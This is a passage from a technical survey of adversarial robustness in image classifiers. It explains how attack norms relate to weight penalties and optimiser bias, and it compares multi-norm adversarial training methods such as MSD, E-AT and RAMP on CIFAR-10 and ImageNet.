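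Because the norm is inside the loss, it behaves differently from an ordinary penalty $\lambda\|w\|$ added to the loss. Doubling the weights from $(3,0)$ to $(6,0)$ doubles the margin left after the l-infinity attack from 1.5 to 3, so the loss falls. As long as every training point keeps a positive margin after the attack, the attack influences the direction of the weights but doesn't keep them small. The norm also has little effect at points with a large remaining margin, because the slope of the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.27 at a remaining margin of 1 to 0.007 at a remaining margin of 5.

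### Linear regression

Ribeiro and colleagues studied the same mechanism in regression with squared error, where the worst case is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i - w\cdot x_i| + \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

They compared it with two standard methods that penalise the coefficients. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error, and Lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero.

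A single data point shows the main difference from ridge regression. Let $y = 1$, let $x$ have l2 length 1, and use an l2 attack. The best weights are $a x$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, and the square root of the loss is $(1-a) + \epsilon a$. The loss is smallest at $a = 1$, which fits the point exactly, when $\epsilon$ is below 1, and at $a = 0$ when $\epsilon$ is above 1. Ridge regression gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks gradually as $\lambda$ grows and fits the point exactly only at $\lambda = 0$.

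Ribeiro and colleagues' theorem covers regression with more coefficients than data points, where many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly (assuming that no data point is a linear combination of the others). The exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial objective if and only if the budget is positive and no larger than a threshold that can be computed from the data. Training on tiny perturbations therefore selects the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm if the attack norm is l-infinity, and the one with the smallest l2 norm if it is l2. In experiments on synthetic data and on wheat genetics, the switch to an exact fit came at the predicted budget.

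At larger budgets, the solutions resemble those of familiar regularisation methods. On records of 442 diabetes patients, l-infinity training gave coefficients almost indistinguishable from those of Lasso. The l2 coefficients were similar to those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget set all the l2 coefficients to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues also derived an l-infinity budget that controls the prediction error on noisy data when there is no attacker. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln d/n}$ for $d$ coefficients and $n$ samples. Unlike the corresponding Lasso penalty, it doesn't depend on how noisy the outputs are. This budget shrinks as the sample grows because it guards against sampling error. An attacker's budget need not shrink, so a single value of $\epsilon$ is unlikely to suit both purposes.

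They then considered what happens when someone picks the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm but faces l-infinity attacks. An attack of size $\epsilon$ increases the expected squared error by at least $\epsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$, and the l1 norm can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the l2 norm. Suppose the weights cover 3,072 pixels and have an l2 norm of 1. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 adds at least about 0.001 to the squared error if one pixel has all the weight, and at least about 3.0 if all pixels have equal weight. The l2 norm is the same in both cases, so keeping it small does not prevent the second. In their experiments, the best attack budget for training was also not always the one used in the test, so the training budget still has to be chosen after the norms are matched.

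### Choosing an explicit weight penalty

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that which norm of the weights to penalise depends on the data as well as the attack norm. Earlier theoretical work recommended penalising the dual of the attack norm, which is l1 for l-infinity attacks and l2 for l2 attacks.

They assumed that some linear classifier $w^\star$ labels every input correctly, even under attack, and bounded the robust error on new data for classifiers that fit $m$ training points with the largest possible robust margin. For l-infinity attacks on $d$-dimensional inputs, the parts of the bounds that depend on the weight norm are

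$$\text{l1:}\quad \frac{\|w^\star\|_1}{2\sqrt m}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\ln 2d}+\epsilon\Big), \qquad \text{l2:}\quad \frac{\|w^\star\|_2}{2\sqrt m}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\epsilon\sqrt d\Big).$$

Only the l2 bound multiplies the attack budget $\epsilon$ by $\sqrt d$. Suppose $d = 512$, and each input and $w^\star$ each have four nonzero entries, all equal to 1. Without the common factor $1/(2\sqrt m)$, the l1 bound is $14.9 + 4\epsilon$ and the l2 bound is $4 + 45.3\epsilon$, so the l2 bound is lower only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.26.

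Tsilivis and colleagues worked through the combinations of sparse vectors, which have few nonzero entries, and dense ones. Their expectations for l-infinity attacks were:

| Weights of the true classifier | Inputs | No attack or a very small one | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | l2 slightly better | About equal |
| Sparse | Dense | l1 better | l1 better |
| Dense | Sparse | l2 better | l2 better |
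| Sparse | Sparse | About equal | l1 better |

These comparisons use upper bounds, so they could easily mislead, and in one case they did. In simulations with dense weights and dense inputs, methods favouring a small l1 norm and those favouring a small l2 norm generalised about equally well without an attack. Under an l-infinity attack, the l1 methods were ahead by more than 20 percentage points when training data were scarce, although the bounds had suggested little difference. As expected, the l1 method had no advantage when the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse.

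Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated the error itself rather than bounding it. Their linear classifier is trained on attacked inputs with an explicit penalty $\lambda\|w\|_r^r$. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the labels come from a linear rule, possibly with noise. The number of training points and the dimension both grow without limit, at a fixed ratio. Their theorem expresses the robust error in terms of three numbers: the overlap between the learned weights and the true ones, and the l2 norm and dual norm of the learned weights.

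For a fixed amount of noise, the error on clean inputs depends only on the angle between the learned and true weights. The extra error under attack comes from correctly classified inputs close enough to the boundary for the attack to push them over, and it rises with $\epsilon\|w\|_*/\|w\|_2$. For example, suppose the classifier has learned a noise-free rule perfectly, with $d = 3{,}072$ and an l-infinity budget of 0.01. If the rule uses one coordinate, the ratio is 0.01 and the attack changes 0.8% of predictions, but if it weights all coordinates equally, these figures rise to 0.55 and 42%.

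An l1 penalty can lower that ratio, but if the true rule is dense, it may also move the classifier away from that rule and cause more errors on clean inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues report that the dual norm can give significantly better robustness and accuracy than other penalties, and that when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack gets stronger. Their inputs are normally distributed and therefore dense, so their result doesn't contradict the case in which Tsilivis and colleagues expect l2 to win.

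### The norm built into the optimiser

Training can regularise the weights even when the objective contains no weight penalty. When many weight vectors classify all the training data correctly, the optimiser determines which of them training approaches. This is called implicit bias. Tsilivis and colleagues analysed it for steepest descent, a family of methods that take whichever step of a given size lowers the loss fastest. Measuring step size with the l2 norm gives gradient descent. The l1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the l-infinity norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

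Suppose some linear classifier withstands every allowed attack on the training set. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm, with infinitesimal steps and an exponential loss, converges in direction to the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|_r \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i)-\epsilon\|w\|_*\ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The optimiser determines the norm in the objective, and the attack determines the norm in the constraint. An equivalent problem is to minimise $\|w\|_r + \lambda\|w\|_*$ subject to a margin of at least 1 on every clean example, where $\lambda$ grows with the attack budget.

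A two-point dataset from Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, is small enough to solve by hand. The points are $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, both with label $+1$. Under an l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ of up to 0.25, the first point is the harder one, and the attack in effect moves it to $(0.5-\epsilon,\ 0.25-\epsilon)$. Gradient descent ends up with weights in that direction:

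| l-infinity budget | Second weight divided by first, gradient descent | Same ratio, coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Coordinate descent minimises the l1 norm, so it uses only the first coordinate from the start. Gradient descent reaches the same solution only when the attack is strong enough. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that at the largest budget any classifier can withstand, all the norms select the same classifier. A mismatched optimiser is therefore most harmful at intermediate budgets. In their simulations, the advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent grew as the budget rose from zero to a quarter of the maximum, and disappeared at larger budgets.

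Infinitesimal steps are a mathematical convenience. An earlier proof for gradient descent allowed finite steps, but they had to shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension. Feng and Paudice showed that gradient descent with any constant step size still converges to the same direction under l-infinity attacks, but very slowly. On the two-point dataset with a budget of 0.25, the distance from the final direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, an expression that still equals 0.19 after a million steps. They also proved that for any positive budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss remains above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the budget. A theorem about the final direction may therefore be a poor guide to a training run of ordinary length, and an explicit penalty is probably a more dependable way to impose a norm.

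Other optimisers tend towards different solutions. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) uses a result by Gronich and Vardi that Adam, the default optimiser in much of deep learning, converges under certain assumptions towards a margin solution in the l-infinity norm of all the parameters. If this also held for adversarial training of a linear model, Adam would tend to produce weights of similar size, which are poorly suited to defending against l-infinity attacks.

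The way a model represents its weights can also change which norm regularises them. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight of a linear classifier as a difference of squares, $w_j = a_j^2 - b_j^2$, and ran gradient descent on $a$ and $b$. The smallest value of $a_j^2+b_j^2$ that produces a given $w_j$ is $|w_j|$, so a small l2 norm of the new parameters means a small l1 norm of $w$. The model can still represent the same classifiers, but in the simulations it generalised much better under l-infinity attacks. They proved only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the smallest l1 norm, but they believe that it approaches a solution that attains the smallest l1 norm.

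### How far this carries over to neural networks

For a network, the closed form survives only as an approximation for small budgets:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_*.$$

Training against an l-infinity attack penalises the l1 norm of the gradient with respect to the input. In a linear classifier, that gradient is a multiple of the weights, so penalising the l1 norm of either also penalises that of the other. In a network, the gradient depends on all the layers together, so an l1 penalty on the parameters does not directly penalise the gradient's l1 norm.

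Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 7 under l-infinity attacks of size 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data, but sign descent was 4.1 percentage points better on the test data, averaged over three runs. Only gradient descent showed robust overfitting. In a linear model, sign descent would be expected to do worse under these attacks because it would keep the l-infinity norm of the weights small. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better. The difference between the two methods grew with larger attack budgets and fewer training images.

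The optimiser matters in these networks, but the linear theory does not predict which one will work best. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an implicit bias that takes effect late in training might contribute to robust overfitting. This would fit the timing of robust overfitting, but three runs on MNIST are weak evidence. Rice, Wong and Kolter's results with weight penalties on CIFAR-10 weakly support the theory, since l1 did slightly better than l2 against l-infinity attacks, but early stopping mattered more than the choice of norm.

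In some regimes, linear analysis may also apply to nonlinear models. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. One patch carried the signal and the others carried noise. When the attack budget was moderate relative to the signal, adversarial training left the attention almost uniform, making the model effectively linear. Their bound on its robust test error involves the signal strength minus the budget, much as the linear margin does. The result depends on very high dimensions and a single attention layer, so it is at most a hint about full-size transformers.

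### What robustness in one norm guarantees in another

A model that withstands every perturbation in one ball also withstands every smaller ball of a different shape that fits inside it. For $d$ coordinates,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad \|\delta\|_1\le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is 55.4. The l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 reaches an l2 length of 1.74 at its corners, but an l2 ball that fits inside can have a radius of only 0.031, because a perturbation of a single value leaves the l-infinity ball at that size. The same reasoning gives the other entries:

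| Ball in which the model is robust | Guaranteed l1 radius | Guaranteed l2 radius | Guaranteed l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| l2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6/255 |
| l1, 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1.0/255 |

Training against l-infinity attacks can guarantee robustness within an l2 radius of 1 only if the model withstands an l-infinity budget of 1, which is the entire range of a pixel. An l2 budget of 1.74 would be needed to cover an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

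These guarantees are pessimistic for most perturbations. A perturbation of l2 length 0.47 in a random direction has about an even chance of lying inside the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, although its length is 15 times the guaranteed radius. But attackers do not choose directions at random, and how much robustness transfers depends on the model. In a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is its margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. If an input lies exactly 8/255 from the boundary in the l-infinity norm, its l2 distance is 1.74 when all 3,072 weights are equal in size and 0.031 when only one is nonzero. A small l1 norm relative to the l2 norm helps against l-infinity attacks, but it also removes the extra l2 distance beyond the guaranteed radius.

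### Measured transfer between norms

The original papers on PGD training and TRADES both reported that networks trained on l-infinity perturbations also withstood l2 attacks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that those l2 attacks were too weak. Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss around each training input, so PGD has only a very small gradient to follow. Their attack adds random noise to the input, averages the gradients at the noisy points, and steps along the average gradient, which approximates the direction in which the loss curves upwards most.

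They tested it on MNIST with budgets of 4.0 in l2 and 0.3 in l-infinity. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the l-infinity ball guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.3, and the l2 ball guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.14. Neither form of training guaranteed robustness to the other attack. The accuracies were:

| Training | PGD, l2 | Li and colleagues' attack, l2 | PGD, l-infinity | Li and colleagues' attack, l-infinity |
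|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, l2 | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, l-infinity | 92.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES, l2 | 91.7% | 81.7% | 19.7% | 16.9% |
| TRADES, l-infinity | 91.7% | 3.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |

Training on l2 perturbations gave little or no protection against l-infinity attacks, and PGD was strong enough to reveal this. PGD training on l-infinity perturbations appeared to transfer almost perfectly to l2 attacks, until the stronger attack reduced l2 accuracy from 92.8% to zero. That attack used an l2 budget of 4.0, which is large enough to change an MNIST digit visibly, but even a budget of 2.0 reduced accuracy to 41%. Networks trained on l-infinity perturbations made for other networks did gain some l2 robustness, keeping about 65% accuracy against both l2 attacks.

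Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi had found on the same dataset that l2 training helped against l-infinity attacks, but they tested smaller perturbations. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10, and suggested that its higher dimension makes it harder for training to flatten the loss in this way. Measurements made seven years ago on small digit classifiers are weak evidence about how much robustness transfers in current networks. But they show that PGD can badly overstate robustness in a norm the model was not trained on, so claims of transfer should be tested with stronger attacks in that norm.

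## Training against several norms at once

Since robustness in one norm guarantees little in another, a model that may face attacks in several norms usually has to be trained on all of them, with a separate attack budget for each. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. None of the norm balls these budgets define contains another, so the training objective has to specify how to combine the three attacks.

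### The union, average and sampled objectives

Write $M_{i,p}(\theta)$ for the highest loss that a perturbation within the budget $\epsilon_p$ can cause on training example $i$. Two ways of combining the norms are

$$\text{union:}\;\; \min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}} M_{i,p}(\theta), \qquad \text{average:}\;\; \min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac13\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}} M_{i,p}(\theta).$$

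A cheaper option draws one norm at random for each batch and trains on that attack alone.

The union objective covers an attacker who tries every norm on each input and uses whichever does the most damage. The average objective covers an attacker who picks a norm at random, regardless of the input. Drawing a random norm for each batch gives the same average loss in expectation. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) treats averaging and sampling as two algorithms for the same problem. Sampling needs about a third as much computation as averaging, but its updates are noisier.

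The mean of three numbers never exceeds their maximum, so the average objective is a lower bound on the union objective. Losses are non-negative, so the maximum also never exceeds the sum, and the union objective is at most three times the average. A low average therefore leaves a good deal of room for a bad worst case. Suppose two models for a two-class problem have the following losses on every example:

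| Model | Loss under l-infinity attack | Loss under l1 attack | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Minimising the average selects model A. Under the l1 attack, A gives the correct label a probability of $e^{-1} = 0.37$, so every l1 attack succeeds. Model B gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 under either attack and withstands both. Union accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under the attacks in every norm, is 0% for A and 100% for B.

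### When robustness in two norms conflicts

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some data no classifier can be robust to both l-infinity and l1 perturbations. In its example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are independent normal variables with variance 1 and a small mean $\eta y$, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt d$ for some constant $\alpha$.

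If $d = 3{,}072$ and $\alpha = 3$, then $\eta = 0.054$. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is robust to any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an l1 perturbation slightly larger than 1 can change its answer. A classifier that adds up the other features is right 99.9% of the time on clean inputs, and changing a typical answer takes an l1 perturbation of about 166. But an l-infinity perturbation of $2\eta = 0.108$ can reverse the mean of every feature in the sum, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%.

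By the theorem, with budgets of $2\eta$ in l-infinity and 2 in l1, every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least one half, which is no better than always guessing the same label. Suppose the l1 attacker reverses the sign of $x_0$ and the l-infinity attacker reverses the means of the other features. An input with label $+1$ after the l1 attack then has the same distribution as an input with label $-1$ after the l-infinity attack. In both cases, $x_0$ is $-1$ with probability $p_0$, and the other features have mean $+\eta$. No classifier can tell these inputs apart, so its error rates on them add up to at least 1. The same is true with the labels exchanged, which gives the bound.

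Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. On CIFAR-10 they found a milder conflict, with budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and 7.8 in l1. Models trained separately for each norm reached robust accuracies of 71.0% for l-infinity and 66.2% for l1, so without conflict a single model could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best single model reached 61.1%.

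### The max and average strategies

Tramèr and Boneh trained that model with the "max" strategy, which runs a separate PGD attack in each norm and updates the model on whichever perturbation has the highest loss for each input. Their "avg" strategy runs the same attacks but updates on all the perturbations, and the model trained this way had a union accuracy of 59.4%. Both models classified every attacked training input correctly, so the remaining errors came from a failure to generalise. They generalised worse than models trained on a single norm.

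The max strategy solves the union objective only if the separate attacks find their true maxima, and the l1 attack is the hardest to get right. The steepest l1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, so attacking an image this way is very slow. Tramèr and Boneh instead change every coordinate whose gradient is above a chosen percentile, then project the perturbation back onto the l1 ball.

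On MNIST, a network trained on all three norms seemed to withstand gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This protects mostly black images against small l-infinity changes, but it also removes the gradients that l1 and l2 attacks follow. Training could therefore lower the union loss by making those two attacks fail, without making the network robust to l1 and l2 changes.

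### Multi steepest descent

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate attacks miss perturbations that a search across all the balls could find. Their multi steepest descent, or MSD, compares the norms at every step of one attack:

1. Start with no perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
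3. From the current perturbation, take one step in each norm, as the separate attacks do.
4. Project each result onto the ball for its own norm.
5. Keep whichever of the three has the highest loss, and repeat from step 2.

The attack can start in the l-infinity ball and finish in the l1 ball, which a PGD attack on a single norm cannot do. The final perturbation always lies within one of the balls, because every step ends with a projection onto one of them.

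Maini and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1:

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
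| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The max strategy targets union accuracy directly, yet it did worse than the average, evidently because the right objective doesn't help much if the inner search is poor. On MNIST, max beat the average, 42.1% to 34.9%, but MSD reached 58.4%. Max was also very sensitive to its settings on MNIST. Only 10% of the configurations tested gave a union accuracy above 40%, whereas around 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

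### Training only on the extreme norms

Every method described so far attacks in all three norms. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) argued that attacking in l1 and l-infinity is enough at the usual budgets. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), attacks each batch in one of these two norms, more often the one in which the model currently has the higher robust error.

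The argument is exact for a linear classifier. An attack lowers the margin by the budget times the dual norm of the weights, so the fall under the union of the three attacks is

$$\max\big(\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1,\; \epsilon_2\|w\|_2,\; \epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\big).$$

Let the weights have an l2 norm of 1, spread equally over some of the 3,072 coordinates. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the margin falls by:

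| Nonzero weights | l-infinity attack | l2 attack | l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 12.00 |
| 382 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The l2 attack is never the worst of the three, even when the weights are unequal. For any weights with an l2 norm of 1, either the l1 or the l-infinity attack lowers the classifier's score by at least 0.61. A linear classifier that withstands both of these attacks therefore also withstands every l2 perturbation up to length 0.61, so training on l2 attacks of length 0.5 adds no robustness.

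The value 0.61 is the radius of the largest l2 ball inside the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls, which contains every weighted average of a point from one ball and a point from the other. A linear classifier that is correct at two points is also correct at every point on the line segment between them, so robustness in both balls extends to the hull. For an arbitrary classifier, robustness is guaranteed only inside the two balls, and the largest l2 ball inside their union has a radius of about 0.22. Croce and Hein conjecture that networks with ReLU units behave approximately like linear classifiers because they are piecewise linear.

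An experiment by Tramèr and Boneh bears on this conjecture. They let an attacker combine a fraction $\beta$ of the l-infinity budget with a fraction $1-\beta$ of the l1 budget, which reaches exactly the points in the convex hull. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.1% under the union of the two attacks to 58.0%, so robustness mostly extended to the hull. Accuracy fell more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, when they combined l-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts of the image, which the geometric argument doesn't cover.

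Croce and Hein then compared the methods by fine-tuning. They took a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, that already withstood l-infinity attacks, and trained it for three more epochs. The times in the last column are per epoch, and the row for the original network gives the time for l-infinity training:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
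| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 38.5% | 7.7% | 151 |
| One norm per batch | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 53.0% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 52.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 52.8% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 53.0% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 53.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Sampling one norm matched the average strategy with a third of the computation, as we would expect of two algorithms for the same objective. E-AT matched the max strategy with about the same saving. The standard deviation of union accuracy over five seeds was up to 0.8 points, so these results are too noisy to rank max, MSD and E-AT. MSD led max by 0.4 points, compared with 12 points in Maini and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different attacks for testing, and starting from a robust network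 may make the max strategy easier to train.

### Tying the predictions under two attacks

Fine-tuning in a new norm can quickly destroy robustness in the old one. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, saw large losses of l-infinity robustness after a single epoch of training on l1 attacks. Their method adds a penalty against this. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Find an l-infinity and an l1 perturbation of every input.
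2. Compute the cross-entropy loss at whichever of the two has the higher loss, as in the max strategy.
3. Select the inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack.
4. On those inputs only, compute the KL divergence from the predictions under the l-infinity attack to the predictions under the l1 attack.
5. Add $\lambda$ times this divergence to the cross-entropy loss and update the model.

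In a two-class problem, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 under the l-infinity attack and 0.3 under the l1 attack, the cross-entropy term is 1.20 and the divergence is 0.53. The penalty pushes predictions under the l1 attack towards the correct predictions that the model already makes under the l-infinity attack. After one epoch of fine-tuning, union accuracy on the training data was 14 points higher than with E-AT and 28 points higher than with l1 attacks alone.

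Jiang and Singh say they chose l-infinity and l1 because those balls have the largest volumes. The standard volume formulas do not support this, because in 3,072 dimensions an l2 ball of radius 0.5 has a larger volume than an l1 ball of radius 12. Croce and Hein's geometric argument is a better reason for the same choice.

RAMP also tries to recover clean accuracy. It trains two copies of the model for an epoch from the same starting point, one on clean inputs and the other on attacked inputs. It then compares the two updates layer by layer and adds the useful part of the clean update to the adversarial one. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 44.6% and a clean accuracy of 81.2%. Fine-tuning larger robust models gave union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

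### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly changes how the network combines what it learns from each norm. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on l-infinity attacks and another on l2 attacks. It keeps a running average of the two copies' weights and, after a warm-up period, periodically restarts both copies from that average. The final model is no larger than an ordinary one.

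The paper reports a "union" score of 55.7% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in l-infinity and 128/255 in l2. This score is the average of the accuracies under the two attacks, 46.2% and 65.1%. The true union accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two, 46.2%. The evaluation includes no l1 attack.

This definition can change which method ranks higher. Suppose one model withstands l-infinity attacks on images 1 to 8 of a set of ten, and l2 attacks on images 5 to 10. Its average accuracy is 70%, but its union accuracy is only 40%. Another model withstands l-infinity attacks on images 1 to 7 and l2 attacks on images 1 to 6, which gives a lower average of 65% but a higher union accuracy of 60%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, RAMP has a lower average (52.0%) than their method but a higher l-infinity accuracy (48.3%). The published numbers aren't enough to determine which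 has the higher true union accuracy. Methods such as RAMP and E-AT were also designed for l1 robustness, which this test doesn't measure.

On CIFAR-100, the printed score for the ResNet-18 is 33.8%, but its two components average 31.2%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255 and 64/255, the average for a ResNet-50 rose only from 46.1% with standard adversarial training to 47.4%.

Two papers from 2026 report true union accuracy over all three norms. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds to RAMP a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds a mixture of experts, a network in which a router chooses between alternative versions of some layers for each input. Zhang and Wang train one network on l1 attacks and another on l-infinity attacks, then fit a curve between the two sets of weights so that the models along it withstand MSD attacks.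 The experts come from models at different points on the curve. ERMC, an earlier method they compare with, takes a single model from such a curve.

| Dataset and network | Budgets (l-infinity, l2, l1) | Method | Clean | Weakest norm | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3% | 59.1% (l1) | 59.1% |
| | | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 59.9% (l1) | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4% | 37.2% (l2) | 37.1% |
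| | | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 37.6% (l2) | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | MSD | 54.7% | 17.6% (l-infinity) | 15.2% |
| | | ERMC | 55.7% | 17.4% (l1) | 15.9% |
| | | Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 19.7% (l-infinity) | 18.2% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Tiny | 4/255, 2.0, 75 | MSD | 69.9% | 38.2% (l-infinity) | 35.8% |
| | | ERMC | 67.2% | 40.5% (l-infinity) | 37.5% |
| | | Robust CurveMoE | 73.6% | 42.0% (l-infinity) | 39.7% |

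The gains from S2O are below one point and may be noise. Jin and colleagues do not report how much the gains vary between runs, and Croce and Hein's experiment had differences of that size between seeds. In their CIFAR-10 results, union accuracy is almost equal to accuracy in the weakest norm. Nearly every image that withstands the strongest attack therefore withstands the other two, so improving accuracy in the other two norms would barely change union accuracy.

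Jin and colleagues' comparison also includes a case where training only on the extreme norms fails. With an l2 budget of 1.5, E-AT reached a union accuracy of 25.5%, against 35.6% for Tramèr and Boneh's method. Its weak point was l2, as expected from the geometry, since the convex hull covers a radius of 0.61, well below 1.5. But the geometry is only a rough guide. With an l-infinity budget of 2/255, the covered radius falls to 0.31, yet E-AT kept 64.1% accuracy against l2 attacks of length 0.5, slightly more than Tramèr and Boneh's method.

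The gains for Robust CurveMoE are larger, but an attacker can also exploit its router. Zhang and Wang tested an l-infinity attack that pushes the router towards the l1 expert while making that expert fail. Accuracy under this attack was 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, both below the reported union accuracies. If these figures are for the complete model, its true union accuracy can be no higher, and on CIFAR-100 it would fall below the 15.9% reported for ERMC. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised experts, accuracy under the ordinary attacks mostly stayed the same or rose, but accuracy under the targeted attack fell to 9.7% on CIFAR-100 and 15.7% on ImageNet-100.

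### The cost in clean and single-norm accuracy

Tramèr and Boneh report that training one model on several attacks usually adds 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate model for each attack. The increase can be smaller for the norm that the network already withstands. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiment, E-AT lowered l-infinity accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 1.0 point, while raising accuracy against l1 attacks by 41 points. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if l1 attacks are a real possibility.

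The training objective affects clean accuracy. The average strategy kept 2 points more than the max strategy in that experiment, and 3.6 points more in Maini and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10. Jiang and Singh attribute the lower clean accuracy of worst-case training to the difference between the perturbed inputs and the clean data. The perturbation budgets probably matter more than the objective. In Jin and colleagues' results, RAMP's clean accuracy fell by 12 points when the l-infinity budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255 and the l2 budget rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

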